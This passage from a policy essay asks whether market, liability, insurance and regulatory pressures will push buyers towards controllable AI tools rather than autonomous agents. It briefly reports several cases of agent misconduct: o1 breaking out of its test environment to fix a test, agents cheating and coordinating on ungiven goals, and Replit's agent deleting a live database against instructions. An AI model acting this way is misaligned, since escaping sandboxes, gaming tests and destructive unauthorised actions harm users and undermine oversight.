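Gwern's other argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a researcher wants to find the dose at which a chemical becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. She needs about a thousand tests if she picks doses at random, but only ten if she uses each result to choose the next dose and halves the remaining range each time. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, became about as good as a professional by studying human games, but surpassed people only by playing against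 itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool.

Even if a developer makes a passive model, a customer can turn it into an agent with ordinary software. A short program sends the model a goal and a list of commands, such as searching the web or running code. The model replies with a command, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. Hobbyists did this with GPT-4 within weeks of its release in March 2023. Their agents mostly got stuck, but agents built the same way with better models are useful. Somebody could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action was most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. LawZero plans to run any actions through separate code with a guardrail, but someone who stole the model could leave that code out.

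*Tools want to become agents* points out that a clever AI asked to plan how to reach a goal may recommend that it be allowed to act, because it is one of the resources available. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training a model to be more effective also makes it behave more like an agent. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

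### How well the objection holds up

Some of the actions that help an AI learn are harmless. Choosing the next dose to test, for example, does not require access to a bank account or freedom to pursue a goal for months. Bengio and colleagues argue that accurate probabilities are enough to design good experiments, without a goal-seeking agent. This answers much of the case for agents that rests on learning, but not the commercial case, since a customer who wants an errand done will still prefer a system that does it.

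When Gwern points out that an agent can choose not to act, he assumes that it will choose well. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio describes agents that cheated on their tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them. Buyers who expect such behaviour may reasonably accept a slower tool. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

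Companies had only begun to adopt agents by the middle of 2025. In a McKinsey survey that summer, 23 per cent of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of AI agents in at least one area, and another 39 per cent were experimenting. The research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40 per cent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear benefits or poor control of risks. Neither the survey nor the prediction suggests that buyers want tools for their own sake. Companies that cancel a project because the agent works badly will probably try again with a better one.

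Specialised systems do best where the data are unlike ordinary text. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, and no chatbot of its time could do the same job. On language tasks, general models have tended to catch up. In 2023 Bloomberg built a model for finance, and within months researchers found that GPT-4 beat it on most of the financial tasks they compared. Two specialised DeepMind systems reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people had translated the problems into formal notation. A year later, more general models reached gold-medal level working in plain English.

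Many products that look specialised run on general models. Suleyman's best example is a medical system that solved 85 per cent of very hard diagnostic cases, while doctors solved about 20 per cent. The doctors had to work without books or colleagues, which makes the gap look larger than it would be in a hospital. The system was software built around general models, and it did best with one from OpenAI. A hospital that bought this narrow tool would therefore help pay for a general model.

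Widespread tools could also make later agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that such an agent could exploit all the planning ability that tools had accumulated by then. The post considers whether researchers should speed up agents and slow down tools, which would mean accepting a danger now to avoid a larger one that careful governments might prevent.

### What pushes buyers towards tools

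Liability works only when the company can pay. Let $\Delta$ be the extra profit from selling an agent instead of a tool, $p$ the extra chance of a disaster, $D$ the damage and $W$ everything the company owns. A company that cares only about money chooses the tool if

$$p\,\min(D,W) > \Delta$$

Suppose the agent adds $5 billion in profit and a 1 per cent chance of $2 trillion in damage, and the company is worth $200 billion. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company cannot pay more than it is worth, so it expects to pay only $2 billion and sells the agent. Strict liability can therefore discourage ordinary accidents but is much weaker against catastrophes. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks in the long run, and would rely on regulators for those.

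Existing laws only weakly encourage companies to build tools instead of agents. A revised EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective software even if they were careful. Since January 2026 California has stopped defendants from arguing that an AI acted on its own. Neither law imposes stricter liability for agents than for tools, but an agent gives its owner more ways to cause harm.

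Insurers have begun to favour narrow AI systems. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude damage caused by generative AI from general business cover. A company whose policy includes such a clause might still be covered for a program that only sorts X-rays. But other insurers now offer policies for AI agents that pass safety tests, which could make cautious buyers more willing to use them.

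Government buyers have encouraged both controllable tools and general-purpose AI. In April 2025 the White House told federal agencies to test AI before using it for important decisions, such as who receives benefits, and to keep people in charge of it. A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their general chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar.

The pressure to build tools is strongest in medicine. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, and nearly all perform a narrow task, such as spotting a possible bleed on a brain scan. A manufacturer must state the intended use and provide evidence for it, which is much easier for one task than for everything a doctor does. Doctors also risk their licences if they rely on bad advice, so many want software they can check.

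Businesses also want predictable products, but after a bad experience they may restrict an agent rather than give it up. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. Replit responded by separating test data from live data, and kept selling the agent.

In most of the economy, the pressure to build autonomous, general systems is stronger than the pressure to build controllable tools. An employer saves a whole salary by replacing a worker with an agent, but only part of one by giving the worker a tool. Developers can spread the cost of a general model over thousands of uses. Armed forces fear that an enemy that doesn't require human checks will react faster, and Gwern argues that a shortage of drone pilots was already eroding human control in the US Air Force.

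### What would count as success

Developers would have changed course if the largest of them stopped training systems that are strong in all three of Aguirre's properties and spent the money on systems that lack one. Customers would also have to find these alternatives good enough to keep buying, and others would have to refrain from taking over the abandoned work. A growing market for tools would not be enough to show this change, because the same company can sell both kinds of system, as Google DeepMind makes AlphaFold and also trains Gemini.

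No law yet requires developers to leave out any of the three properties. LawZero (2026) quotes the German digital minister calling Scientist AI an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents", but LawZero also expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for today's frontier models. If the guardrails work, they could make agents easier to sell. Medical devices are the clearest case of a law and a market that favour tools, because a manufacturer must prove that a diagnostic device does a particular job before selling it. But a company that trains a frontier model doesn't need the FDA's approval until somebody wants to sell the model as a medical device.
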